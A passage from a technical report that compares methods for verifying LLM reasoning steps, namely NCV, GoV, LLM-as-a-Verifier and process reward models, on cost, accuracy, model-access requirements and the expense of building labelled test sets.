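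Costs rise quickly with longer tasks and repeated checks. In their main tests, Kwok and colleagues scored each pair of attempts eight times on each of three criteria, for 24 calls per pair. Comparing all ten pairs among five attempts therefore takes 240 calls, each with two complete attempts as input.

Using more pivots may not be worth the extra model calls. In the tournament among 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, going from one pivot to five raised the number of comparisons over the whole benchmark from 2,570 to 6,609. Each comparison takes 24 calls, so the increase added about 97,000 calls for a gain of less than half a task out of 89.

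### NCV: short verdicts on single claims

If generating text is the main expense, one remedy is to have the verifier give verdicts without explanations. *NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) describes such a method, Node-wise Consistency Verification. (This is a different team from the one behind Qwen's PRMs.) The method splits a solution into nodes, ideally with one claim in each. For each node, the model receives the problem and the nodes that have already passed, and gives a verdict of at most four tokens. It does this three times, and the majority verdict counts. As in GoV, checking stops at the first rejected node.

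In the earlier snowshoe problem, for example, the model would only have to answer "incorrect" to the claim that 24 legs need 24 pairs.

The table gives the average first-error F1 on ProcessBench with Qwen2.5-32B, along with the reported number of tokens per solution.

| Method | F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 45.2 | 177.4 |
| Single pass, eight votes | 49.3 | 1,619.2 |
| NCV, one short verdict per node | 54.9 | – |
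| NCV, three short verdicts per node | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| NCV, three verdicts with written reasoning | 69.0 | – |

Splitting the solution adds about 10 points even without any written reasoning, and taking three verdicts adds another 6.5. Writing out the reasoning is worth a further 7.6. (The paper's main results list the 69.0 as the score for short verdicts, but its own comparison of the variants gives them 61.4. The lower figure is more plausible, since the larger 72B model scores 63.3.)

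By this count, NCV uses 6 times fewer tokens than a single pass and 58 times fewer than eight votes. However, the count appears to cover only output tokens. The single pass in Fang and colleagues' test had an average input of 527 tokens per GSM8K solution, so a total of 177 can't include input tokens.

The saving is much smaller when input tokens are counted. If NCV used as many input tokens per GSM8K solution as GoV did, it would cost about $0.0005 at Fang and colleagues' prices, which is half of GoV's cost but nearly twice that of a single pass. It would cost more if the provider charged for the input again for each of the three verdicts. The short answers do save time, because a model generates output tokens one after another but can process input tokens in parallel.

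The accuracy gains also depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues report that NCV averages only 2 points above eight votes with Qwen2.5-72B, and that the two tie at 58.0 with Llama-3.3-70B. On GSM8K, Llama scores 12 points lower with NCV than with eight votes. On the three parts of ProcessBench that Fang and colleagues also used, the 72B model scores 5 to 9 points lower with NCV than with GoV, which lets the model explain each verdict.

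### What each method needs from a model

Some verifiers work with any model that can answer a question, while others need the probabilities behind its answers, or its weights and internal signals, which companies often keep private. These requirements can apply to the model that checks the solution or the model that wrote it.

| Method | Access to the checking model | Access to the model that wrote the solution |
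|---|---|---|
| Single-pass prompting, GoV, NCV | Text only | Text only |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | Token probabilities | Text, or video for robots |
| ThinkPRM | Weights for training, token probabilities for scoring | Text only |
| Score-only PRMs, including uPRM | Weights for training, internal states for scoring | Text only |
| Zhou and colleagues' strictness adjustment | Internal states, which it also changes | Text only |
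| RoCo-Rethink | No separate checking model | Router probabilities |

Fang and colleagues call GoV model-agnostic, and it can both run on any capable model and check any model's work. A PRM is model-agnostic only in what it can check. It can score a solution from GPT-5.5 as easily as one from an open model, though perhaps less accurately if the style is unfamiliar, but an outsider can't turn GPT-5.5 itself into a PRM by adding a scoring layer.

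RoCo-Rethink looks for uncertain routing inside a mixture-of-experts model, so unlike RoCo-PRM and the other methods in the table, it needs more than text from the model that wrote the solution.

Training-free methods don't necessarily work with every model. LLM-as-a-Verifier needs token probabilities, which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't return, so it can't run on them directly. Kwok and colleagues suggest having GPT-5.5 first compare two attempts in writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does return probabilities, then reads the attempts and GPT-5.5's analysis and supplies the scores.

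On pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts, this two-model method ranked 80.1% correctly after one check, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own written scores. However, the written scores tied in 10.9% of cases, and the test counted ties as failures. Breaking the ties at random would bring GPT-5.5 to about 80.4% without a second model. After 16 checks, GPT-5.5 with random tie-breaking reaches 81.6%, against 81.2% for the two models together. A user limited to text output may therefore lose very little accuracy on this task by using the written scores and breaking ties at random.

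### Labelled test data

Measuring how well a training-free method works still requires some labels. For uPRM, training curves were enough to choose one important setting, but ProcessBench's human labels were needed to show that the finished verifier found errors.

Choosing a prompt also requires labels. On Hard2Verify, asking for a verdict on every step raised first-error F1 for 12 of the 23 prompted models and lowered it for the other 11. Pandit and colleagues advise finding the better prompt for each verifier separately, which requires solutions whose errors are already known.

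PRMs have a similar problem with thresholds. Pandit and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on 100 labelled solutions and found that the choice could change a PRM's results considerably. Those 100 solutions were half of the benchmark, which is probably why the PRMs' published scores seem to cover only the other half. Testing a prompt or threshold on the same solutions used to choose it would make the verifier look better than it is.

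A small test set is enough to spot a bad verifier, but not to tell which of two good ones is better. If a verifier judges 80 of 100 solutions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. Reducing it to 3 points takes nearly 700 solutions. At Hard2Verify's average of 153 minutes per solution, labelling 100 solutions takes 255 hours, and labelling 700 takes almost 1,800.

Both kinds of verifier need this test data, so it raises the total cost without changing the break-even point much. A developer who has paid for step labels can set some aside for testing, but one who chose a training-free verifier to avoid labelling has to build a labelled test set from scratch. In a new subject, that test set may cost more than all the model calls.
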